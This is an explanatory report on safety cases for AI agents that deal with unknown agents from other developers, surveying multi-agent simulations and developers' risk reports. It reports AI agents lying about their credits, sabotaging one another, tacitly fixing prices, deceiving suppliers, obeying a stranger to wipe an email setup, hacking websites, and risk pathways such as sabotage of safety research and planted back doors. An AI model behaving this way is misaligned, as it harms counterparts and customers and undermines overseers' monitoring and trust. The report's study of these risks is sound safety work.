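# Safety cases for AI agents that will meet unknown agents from other developers

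## What is a safety case, and why do unknown counterparts make one hard to write?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Operators of British nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

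AI agents complicate that work. An agent is a software system that uses a large language model to plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal that a person sets. An agent that books freight or buys equipment may well deal with a counterpart, which is an agent that someone else built or runs. The developer, who trains the model or builds the agent, and the deployer, who puts it to work and sets its permissions, can study their own agent at length. But they may know almost nothing about its counterparts, some of which will not exist until after they write the safety case.

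### The parts of a safety case

Much of the vocabulary of safety cases comes from Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments as diagrams that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, maintains the definitions in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The diagram starts with a top claim, for instance that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The author breaks this into sub-claims, such as that the system tolerates the failure of any single component, and explains how they support the top claim. The bottom of the diagram shows the evidence, such as test results or a fault tree, which maps the combinations of faults that would produce a given hazard.

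The argument also includes context and assumptions, which set the conditions under which it holds. Context sets the scope of a claim, for example "all identified hazards". An assumption is a statement that must be true for the argument to work but that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, for example that the list of hazards contains every credible one. SCSC cautions that drawing an argument in this form does not establish that it is true.

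A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that has successfully tested its emergency protocol. Evidence that the company might not follow the protocol in a real emergency is a defeater for the claim that the test represents real use. Whoever is writing the case can then change the system or the argument, or record the defeater as a residual doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires a documented search for defeaters, because people building a case for a system tend to interpret evidence in its favour. Barrett and colleagues propose a court-like process in which the developer argues for safety and challengers, first from inside the company and then from outside, argue against it.

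Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold, and calculated that an assessor would need 99.3% confidence in each one to reach 95% confidence in the whole (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Simply adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives nearly the same result, a total doubt of 4.9%. The calculation treats the components as independent, and an argument with several separate lines of support for one claim might do better. But because all seven components must hold, an assessor with only 80% confidence in one could have at most 80% confidence in the whole, however thoroughly the developer had settled the other six.

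### From reactors to language models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s. Regulators in these industries set safety goals and left operators to justify how they met them. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks robust evidence of effectiveness and can degenerate into paperwork. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues offered an early framework for advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), and later that year *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued for using the method in both company policy and regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute had already published work on safety cases by 2025, when its researchers Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases* that they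 could help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The same team (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) conceded in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins reported that safety cases had a place in leading developers' safety policies and urged AI researchers to learn more from the older discipline.

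Habli and colleagues object that safety arguments for frontier AI have mostly been about what a model can do, apart from any specific deployment, whereas safety engineers have usually argued about a system doing a particular job in a particular place.

### Why every claim depends on a setting

The complaint matters because a safety claim has no definite meaning unless it specifies a setting. The British defence standard that Habli and colleagues quote requires a system to be "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". SCSC states the rule more generally: "Claims can only be asserted to be true in a specified context."

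Clymer and colleagues include the same rule in their framework. The developer first defines the "macrosystem", which is all the models, other software and people it proposes to deploy. It also defines the deployment setting, which is what the macrosystem will interact with, such as users and online services. The case covers a fixed deployment window, and regulators would have to reassess it before extending that window. The developer must also justify its assumptions about the setting. For example, Clymer and colleagues mention the assumption that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service.

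In this scheme, a counterpart is part of the setting, which is hard to specify when the counterpart is unknown. A developer can write "the agent will negotiate with sellers' agents" in the context box, but those words don't limit what the sellers' agents are or do. The evidence is also weaker, because a test against ten known counterparts doesn't show what will happen with an eleventh. Clymer and colleagues use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the test environment and the one in which the system runs. Whether the assumptions hold also depends partly on what other people do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild form of this problem inside a single product, where a company builds on another firm's model and the firm updates it without notice, so the configuration the company assured no longer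 exists. With a counterpart, the company may have no supplier relationship through which to ask about changes.

One partial remedy is to write down the assumptions. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a record for each defeater that includes the premises behind it, so that reviewers can reopen the question when the context changes. This works only if someone notices the change, and the owner of a counterpart on the open internet has no duty to announce a change.

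People have always done business with strangers, and companies manage the risk with spending limits, separation of duties and checks on suppliers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that much of this carries over to agents, but they also list ways in which agents differ from people. Agents can act faster than a supervisor can intervene. A flaw in one design recurs in every copy, so many copies can fail at once. Agent identities are short-lived, and neither dismissal nor liability deters software. A deployer can therefore borrow the old controls, but their success among people is weak evidence of how they will perform among agents.

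### A purchasing agent on the open web

Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace, where it bargains with sellers' agents. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in its access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

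Without the marketplace, the company's purchasing agent has the same $20,000 budget but must find sellers on the open web. It can search for suppliers, read their pages, exchange messages with their agents and disclose the information suppliers need to prepare a quote. It can accept an offer on the company's behalf and pay for it, up to $20,000 in total, without asking anyone. Its working memory holds the company's specifications, delivery date and maximum price, along with the quotes received so far. It cannot raise its own budget.

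The most obvious harm is a bad commitment. The agent might overpay, order the wrong equipment or accept terms that the two sides read differently. Reid and colleagues point out that even a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things to the sender and the receiver. Once the seller has shipped goods or engaged subcontractors, the buyer cannot reverse the deal alone. The budget caps what the agent pays, but it does not fully limit the loss, because an agent with authority to accept terms could also agree to a renewal or a cancellation penalty.

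The agent could also leak data, which the company cannot take back once a seller has it. Negotiation requires some disclosure, and the agent could easily reveal too much. A seller needs the specification, for example, but would also profit from knowing the buyer's highest price. Reid and colleagues attribute part of this risk to how developers train language models. The training is mainly for conversation with one user, so the models are unreliable at tracking which of several parties is allowed to know what.

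Collusion on price is harder to detect than a bad commitment or a leak, which the company could find in its own logs. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), gives the example of two pricing agents in separate organisations. Each raises its price by a dollar, sees that the other has matched the rise instead of undercutting it, and plans to continue. Nobody told either agent to collude, and the two never exchanged a message. The purchasing agent would be a victim of such collusion, but it could also contribute to it. If it shows one seller's quote to another in the hope of a discount, it gives the sellers' agents the information they need to match each other. Each colluding quote may look ordinary by itself, and the pattern may be visible only in the records of many buyers and sellers.

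### Four kinds of ignorance about counterparts

The company's ignorance about the sellers' agents has four parts, and information that reduces one of them may do nothing for the others.

The company does not know which counterparts exist. Reid and colleagues warn that in an open environment, where agents meet without shared rules or a common authority, a deployer may be unable to tell whom the other party works for, or even whether it is an AI. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. The purchasing agent might receive five competing quotes that all come from one firm using five names. A reliable identity register would help, but a verified name is little evidence of how an agent will behave.

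The company also does not know how the counterparts will behave. It cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of another organisation's agent. Watching from outside can reveal an example that shows the agent can deceive, but Reid and colleagues note that showing it cannot would take exhaustive testing against an opponent that may be trying to hide the ability. The uncertainty remains even if the seller has good intentions, because developers do not currently train language-model agents to handle strategic interactions with competing or adversarial agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The purchasing agent has the same gap in its training, and its behaviour can vary with the agents it meets.

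Even if the company could inspect every seller's agent today, it would not know how those agents will change. Sellers will switch models, rewrite instructions and add tools, and new sellers will arrive. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a market with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later it may face dozens, all competing for scarce slots with altered strategies. The test result would then be out of date, even though the booking agent itself had not changed. A deployer can partly address this by repeating its tests, provided that it can tell when the population, the mix of agents that its own agent meets, has changed enough to require it.

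The remaining unknown is whether counterparts will adapt to this particular agent. Suppose the purchasing agent tends to accept the third offer. A seller's agent that keeps records of past negotiations, or a seller who studies them, could learn to leave the real discount out of the first three offers. Reid and colleagues argue that when agents meet repeatedly and gain by extracting more value, strategies that extract more will spread, whether or not the agents' owners approve. Unlike ordinary changes in counterparts, this adaptation is a response to the deployer's own release. The more copies of the agent the company runs, the more practice its counterparts get. A developer can simulate adaptive opponents before release, but real counterparts begin responding only once the agent is in use, so the result depends on how well the developer has guessed how they learn.

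### What a deployer can know and control

How much these gaps matter depends on the rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | What a deployer can know | What a deployer can control |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The objectives, permissions and records of all the agents, though their interaction can still produce surprises | Every agent and the channels between them; it can test or halt the whole system |
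| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Its own agents in full; the others as far as the rules provide for disclosure, joint testing or shared logs | Its own agents; the common rules and infrastructure only together with the other participants or through a mediator |
| Open environments: no central authority | Its own agents; about others, mostly unverified claims, unless both sides have adopted a voluntary standard | Its own agents' powers, their spending and activity limits, and its choice of whom to deal with |

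The original marketplace example falls under federated governance. The operator could require sellers to register and to test their agents jointly with buyers' agents. It could also impose a cooling-off period before a purchase becomes final, which would have given the buyer time to catch the mistaken limit. On the open web, the buyer has these protections only if the seller offers them.

A deployer chooses its tier by deciding where its agent will operate, and it can do so without realising. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen with systems built for human customers. Once a customer sends an agent to the help desk in their place, the company has an unknown counterpart inside a system it thought it governed alone. A safety case that assumes customers are human would then be out of date, even though the company had changed nothing.

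Reid and colleagues describe two approaches for deployers who do enter open environments. The first is to restrict the agent to a few tools, narrow goals and fixed message formats. The purchasing agent might then collect quotes on a standard form and leave acceptance to an employee, which would remove much of the risk but also much of the reason for having the agent. The second is "polycentric governance", in which organisations voluntarily adopt common standards for identity and conduct, and their agents seek out others that meet them. The technical standards for identity are mature, but agents still lack a widely trusted body to issue the credentials. One partial step is Mastercard's Agent Pay, which since January 2026 has let merchants and banks in Australia recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. This helps a seller identify a buyer's agent but gives the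 buyer no information about the seller's agent.

In the meantime, Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any counterpart may be adversarial, however cooperative it first appears. The company then doesn't have to predict what typical sellers' agents will do, but it does have to show that its purchasing agent stays safe against a capable adversary, which is much harder than showing that it stays safe with ordinary sellers.

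## How much does an agent's behaviour depend on the agents it meets?

Experiments published in 2026 suggest that an agent's behaviour varies with the agents it meets, so tests of an agent on its own may not show how it will behave in a market. The clearest way to measure this effect is to keep the agent fixed and change its counterparts, but few researchers have done so. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations, and it ranges from controlled comparisons over hundreds of episodes to a single act of revenge by an agent in a simulated town.

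### Five simulated towns

The most elaborate of these experiments is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from Emergence AI, a company that builds agents for businesses. The researchers put ten agents into each of five copies of a simulated town and ran them for 15 days. Four of the towns each used one model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini). The fifth mixed the models, with three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. The towns had the same map, rules, tools, starting resources and set of ten roles, and differed only in their models.

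Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent began with three. An agent could get more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on grants, by asking for a gift, or by stealing. The agents also governed the town, and could change the constitution, redistribute resources or remove an agent if 70% of them voted for the proposal. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the software allowed all three.

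The towns ended in very different states. In the table below, crimes are successful punches, thefts and arsons, and their totals come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Most of the proposal counts and approval rates come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. The approval percentages are approximate because Gizmodo treats approval as the share of proposals that passed, whereas Akkil and colleagues define it as the share of individual votes in favour.

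| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 59 | 63% |

In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day, and the victim hit back within a minute. Threats and a theft followed within 90 minutes, and all the agents were dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but neglected their own survival, and all died within a week. The Gemini agents survived despite 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts, according to the business news site Verdict. The Claude agents cast 332 votes, almost all in favour, which Akkil and colleagues regard as rubber-stamping. Agents in the mixed town voted more than those in any other town but agreed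 less.

The Claude agents had no recorded crimes, but they were not always honest, which a count of crimes alone would miss. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible lies in every town, then checked the flags against the credit ledger. They confirmed 18 false pleas of poverty in the Claude town, more than in any other. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and would soon shut down, although the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. The agents often sent the same plea to several neighbours, so there were far fewer than 18 separate episodes.

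### The same models in mixed company

The mixed town is the most relevant to encounters with unknown agents, because each model also appears in a town with only copies of itself. Akkil and colleagues compared the share of each model's actions that broke the explicit rules.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
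| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's behaviour changed most. Its three agents in the mixed town committed ten violations in 2,277 actions, about a tenth of the roughly 105 expected at the rate seen in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the majority around them, who rarely broke the rules, restrained them. The experiment cannot rule out a simpler explanation. Agents in the all-Grok town tended to answer one attack with another, and a Grok agent with only two others like it has fewer chances to start such a chain.

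The changes for Gemini and GPT-5-mini are too small to support strong conclusions. The Gemini figure combines three agents whose individual rates ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, so a fall of about one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Two of those agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents in the mixed town. The GPT-5-mini figure is based on only five violations.

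Emergence AI most emphasises the Claude result, which was three violations in 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three on the tenth day, when it threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. By then, Flora had been setting fire to buildings for almost a week, and had set fire to Kade's home and the library twice each. In the all-Claude town, the agent with Kade's name and role took 1,826 actions without a violation.

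Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. But the agent in the Claude town may have been just as ready to retaliate and never had a reason to, since nobody there burned down Kade's home. The difference matters for a safety case because a developer can look for a readiness to retaliate by provoking the agent before release. A gradual change in the agent's norms would be much harder to find, as it would appear only after long exposure to particular counterparts.

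Timing is a problem for either explanation. Akkil and colleagues found that the towns' crime records diverged within the first week, and they hope early readings could give warning of later trouble. But a one-week test of Kade in the mixed town would have recorded no violations.

Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 lies in the mixed town, none of them by a Claude agent, although Claude agents had told the most lies in a town of their own. This also suggests that being around badly behaved agents doesn't simply make Claude behave worse. But the mixed town had only two Claude agents, so this result too may be due to chance.

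### Limits of the simulation

The published figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but the numbers varied. They present the results as illustrations rather than causal claims about the models. Each town had ten agents, so one or two can determine the total, as Flora and Mira did.

Some of the records are also hard to reconcile. Emergence AI counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent shows 237 violations. Akkil and colleagues give the number of Flora's arsons as 56 in one place and 28 in another. They also report that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. Emergence AI's summary dates the levelling-off to the deaths of seven of the ten agents, which would be enough to explain it.

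The prompts encouraged some of the trouble. Each agent had to maintain an "influence" score. The instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, though they also said that violence was criminal. The instructions for the conflict mediator role included "manufacture productive conflict". A company is unlikely to give its purchasing agent such instructions, so the crime rates are a poor guide to how that agent would behave or what it would encounter. The prompts distort the comparison between towns less, because every town used the same ones.

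Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions of each developer's models to limit the cost of running ten agents for two weeks, and they acknowledge that flagship models might behave differently. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it recommends "formally verified safety architectures" as the remedy and, as Gizmodo points out, sells them.

### Claude agents among liars and rivals

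Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled set of experiments. In one, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others.

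As the dishonest scout lied more, the agents' decisions got worse, by an amount that depended on the model. Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line, kept its accuracy near 0.85, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Because the scouts followed a script, the researchers could change only one counterpart's honesty, which Emergence World could not do. A safety case that gives a single accuracy figure is incomplete unless the developer also says how dishonest it expects the agent's sources to be and justifies that expectation. Even then, a real seller might not lie at a steady rate, and could build trust over several small orders before lying about a large one.

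In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. In 98% of the Mythos 5 runs, the conflict ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked out the others or never reached a settlement.

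The 98% figure overstates how peaceable Mythos 5 was, because in some runs an agent won by force before reversing what it had done and making peace. A truce also doesn't necessarily serve the agents' users. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which programming language performed best. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own entry. It won, and the other two agents gave up the task their users had set. Other truces ended with a request for a human to intervene, which a deployer would probably prefer.

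Anthropic also tested whether agents would fix prices, using a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers go to the cheapest. Between three and eight agents took part, all with the same costs and all told to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public price list. This is close to the silent collusion that Australia's industry department warned about.

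The number of agents that an agent meets can matter as well as their character. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together, the share of their contributions that reached the final program fell as the group grew from 10 to 80 agents. The fall was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In another experiment, agents that shared a limited computing queue kept requesting a place, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. An agent that would be harmless as a service's only user can help bring the service down when many other agents behave the same way.

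Every language model in these experiments was a version of Claude, and in most of them the agents were copies of one another, so the results are only indirect evidence about populations of agents from several developers. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, which may make it easier for them to reach a truce or form a cartel. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and different makers, though it still expects them to act more alike than people would. The truce rate for Mythos 5 was measured only between copies of Mythos 5, so it doesn't show what happens when one agent stands down and another developer's agent does not.

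### Price-fixing between developers' models

Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI security company Andon Labs, mixes models from different developers. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals, which leads to price wars. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 went to extreme lengths to beat its competitors and formed a cartel.

The conduct of later Claude models improved with Opus 4.8, then worsened with the next model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) describes a worrying trend across Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, whose tactics included forming price cartels, lying about refunds and using supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and used none of the other tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a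 cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

When Fable 5 competed in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5, only Fable 5 initiated collusion. A test with only the other two models might therefore never have shown how they respond to an offer to fix prices. They would first receive such an offer when a model like Fable 5 entered the market.

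Agents also differ in how often they keep agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and then broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

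These results are closer to the purchasing agent's situation than the simulated towns are, because the agents trade for profit and deal with both suppliers and rivals. But the results mainly show how models differ from one another. Andon Labs would have to run the same model many times against different rivals to learn how much its conduct depends on them.

### Hardening an agent against bad counterparts

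Developers have good reason to make agents warier. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, memory and computers, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. One researcher asked another person's agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a message, so it offered to reset its whole email setup. After the researcher approved this twice, the agent did the reset and lost access to its mail. The agent's owner had not agreed to the secrecy or the reset.

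The study is weak evidence about how agents respond to other agents. People initiated most of what happened, and Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures rather than measure how often they occur. They also gave the agents more freedom than the software's security guidance recommends. However, they did see unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and an agent that obeys a persistent human stranger may well obey a persistent unknown agent too.

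Developers can respond by training agents to resist manipulation, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this can make agents behave worse in other ways. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 with a component that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. It left that component out of Opus 4.8's training after finding that the component had contributed to misbehaviour. Opus 4.8 then treated its competitors and customers better in Andon Labs' tests, as described above. But Anthropic found it somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic says its separate safeguards close this gap in practice.

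An agent that has learned to expect exploitation may bluff, withhold information or try to exploit its counterpart first, and these habits harm honest counterparts as much as dishonest ones. The purchasing agent could, for example, invent quotes from rivals even when a seller offers a fair price. But if the developer removes the training that produced this behaviour, the next dishonest seller may find the agent easier to fool.

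It is unclear how strong the trade-off is. The component taught business skills as well as robustness, so the misbehaviour may have come from learning to pursue profit rather than from learning to resist hostile agents. Opus 4.8 also made less money than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs suspects that memory was part of the reason. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

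Another of Anthropic's experiments tested the opposite of gullibility. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. To succeed, an agent had to speak up against the apparent consensus and the others had to believe it. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of episodes. Groups of other models did so in 17% to 36%, even though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

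An agent that trusts too readily does badly with the lying scout, and one that trusts too little fails to learn from an honest colleague. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting overall would fix one problem and worsen the other. However, Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, which suggests that a model better at working out whom to believe could make fewer errors of both kinds. Anthropic also points out that people rely on courts, reputations and colleagues who remember who lied, as well as on good judgement, and agents mostly lack equivalents.

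Reid and colleagues advise deployers to treat any counterpart as a possible adversary. A deployer can do this by limiting what its agent may spend, sign or disclose, and those limits work the same way whether or not the counterpart is honest. A deployer that instead makes its agent more suspicious also needs to test how the agent treats counterparts that have done nothing wrong.

### How firm the evidence is

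The evidence is broadest for price collusion. Anthropic and Andon Labs each found it, in different simulations and across several generations of models. Anthropic found it even when the agents could not talk to each other. But most of the models were Claude, and the simulations had no real customers. The effect of a lying source is also well supported, because Anthropic controlled how often the source lied and found the same ranking of models in four scenarios. However, all of that evidence comes from Anthropic testing its own products.

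Only Emergence World compares how often the same model breaks rules among copies of itself and in a mixed population. Its Grok result is large but comes from one published run, and its Claude result is a single quarrel. The evidence that hardening makes agents behave worse is even weaker. It comes mainly from a case where Anthropic removed one training component from one model and changed two things at once in doing so.

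A single study can be enough to challenge a safety case. The tenfold change in Grok's conduct is a credible reason to doubt any claim that tests against copies of an agent predict how it will treat strangers. But a developer could not use the same result for reassurance, for instance to argue that a law-abiding majority will restrain a badly behaved agent. That argument would need many runs in which only the other agents changed.

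## What do developers' published safety arguments say about other developers' agents?

Leading AI developers have published detailed arguments about what their models might do inside the organisations that use them, but much less about how those models deal with another developer's agents. The gap is easiest to see in Anthropic's work, because the company sets out its argument claim by claim.

### Anthropic's case for its own models

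Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is close to a safety case in form. Its section on misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its makers would object to) makes eight main claims, most with sub-claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong, explains that this section covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally.

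Anthropic considers a narrow kind of harm, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions and so makes some much greater harm more likely. It lists eight pathways to this. Most would happen inside Anthropic, such as a model sabotaging safety research or planting back doors in code for a later model to use. Two concern other AI developers and major governments, but in both the model is already working inside the organisation it harms. None of the eight involves Claude meeting an agent made by another developer.

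The argument therefore doesn't cover the purchasing agent's likely failures. A bad contract, a leaked price limit or an unspoken price-fixing arrangement would hurt the company without leading to catastrophe by any of the eight pathways. Many such failures would also be honest mistakes, which Anthropic does not count as misalignment. Anthropic openly acknowledges this choice of scope and says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important.

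A counterpart could still affect the risks that Anthropic does cover. Anthropic divides those risks by type of misalignment, and for each type the risk is a product:

risk = (probability that the misalignment occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm that nobody prevents)

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context" (quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*), and messages from another agent are part of that context. If Claude behaved badly only after a certain kind of provocation, that would be "context-dependent" misalignment, which arises under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. In the simulated towns, Grok broke rules about ten times as often in one population as in another. If the first factor rose tenfold and the other two stayed the same, the product would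 also rise tenfold.

Anthropic rates the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment as low, but less confidently than for misalignment that would show up across many situations. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". Neither the main claims nor the listed limitations address unknown agents from other developers more directly than this. A developer adapting the argument for an open market would need to name those agents as a source of such contexts and say which ones it had tested with.

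### Internal and external use

Anthropic treats use by outsiders in a separate sub-claim of about one page, compared with about six pages for the matching argument about reversible harm from internal use. It considers catastrophic harm from internal use "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from external use only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. For external use, it relies more on the judgement that harm is improbable in the first place. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the reason is that external use is probably lower in volume and more conservative.

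That reasoning concerns how much and how boldly outsiders use the model, which is separate from whom the model deals with. Even a cautious company with one purchasing agent exposes the model to every seller on the open web. The relevant population of users is also large, since Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that it knew less about how other organisations used its models than about its own use.

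The argument for internal use is stronger partly because Anthropic can watch what happens. The argument is that a model set on causing harm would probably try several times, many of the attempts would happen on systems that Anthropic monitors, and Anthropic would probably detect at least one and could then act to prevent the harm. On the open web, part of the activity happens on the other party's systems, so a deployer could log every message its purchasing agent sent and still miss what a seller's agent did with the information.

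Mowshowitz doubts that the monitoring is reliable even within Anthropic. He cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. The lapse happened in testing rather than in everyday use, so it does not refute the four-step argument, but it is a good reason to want evidence for the detection step in particular.

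The February report comes closer to an assumption about the population. Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models and also the risk "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". This helps avoid blaming or excusing one company for an industry's risk, but it doesn't address the purchasing agent's problem, which is that some sellers' agents will be built differently. The report also briefly discusses limited opportunities for collusion, as part of the argument that models could not undermine Anthropic's alignment tests. That discussion concerns collusion that would undermine the safety evidence, rather than collusion between a buyer's and a seller's agents that could harm a customer.

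Outside review has so far kept to the same scope. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, examines the August argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A review on those terms can test the argument's reasoning but cannot supply new evidence about how the models behave with unfamiliar agents.

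### Google DeepMind's case in a customer's hands

Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse it as a component of a hypothetical customer's own safety case. The customer, RobotCorp, has robots that work alongside people and wants a frontier coding agent to write product code.

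The component did not fit as it stood, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues replaced the inherited justification for relying on oversight with a new argument about overseeing the code. They also raised three timing problems with the claim that someone could take the agent down: a delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capability during the period the claim covers, and faulty code that is already in products. The purchasing agent has a problem like the last one, because stopping the agent does not cancel a contract it has signed.

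RobotCorp is fictional, and the researchers played the roles of its decision-makers, so the exercise shows only that such a transfer takes work. It also involves a single customer and a coding agent, with no rival or seller for the agent to deal with. A safety case for the purchasing agent would need the same changes and also an account of its counterparts. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that customers would benefit from safety cases for the model as a component, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

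### OpenAI and the assumption that agents work alone

OpenAI and Google took part in a pilot assessment that was also about internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of rogue deployment, in which agents run without the developer's authorisation, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Internal use is a good place to begin because agents inside a developer may have access to its code, its safety research and the training of future models, and the developer can give an evaluator records of what they did.

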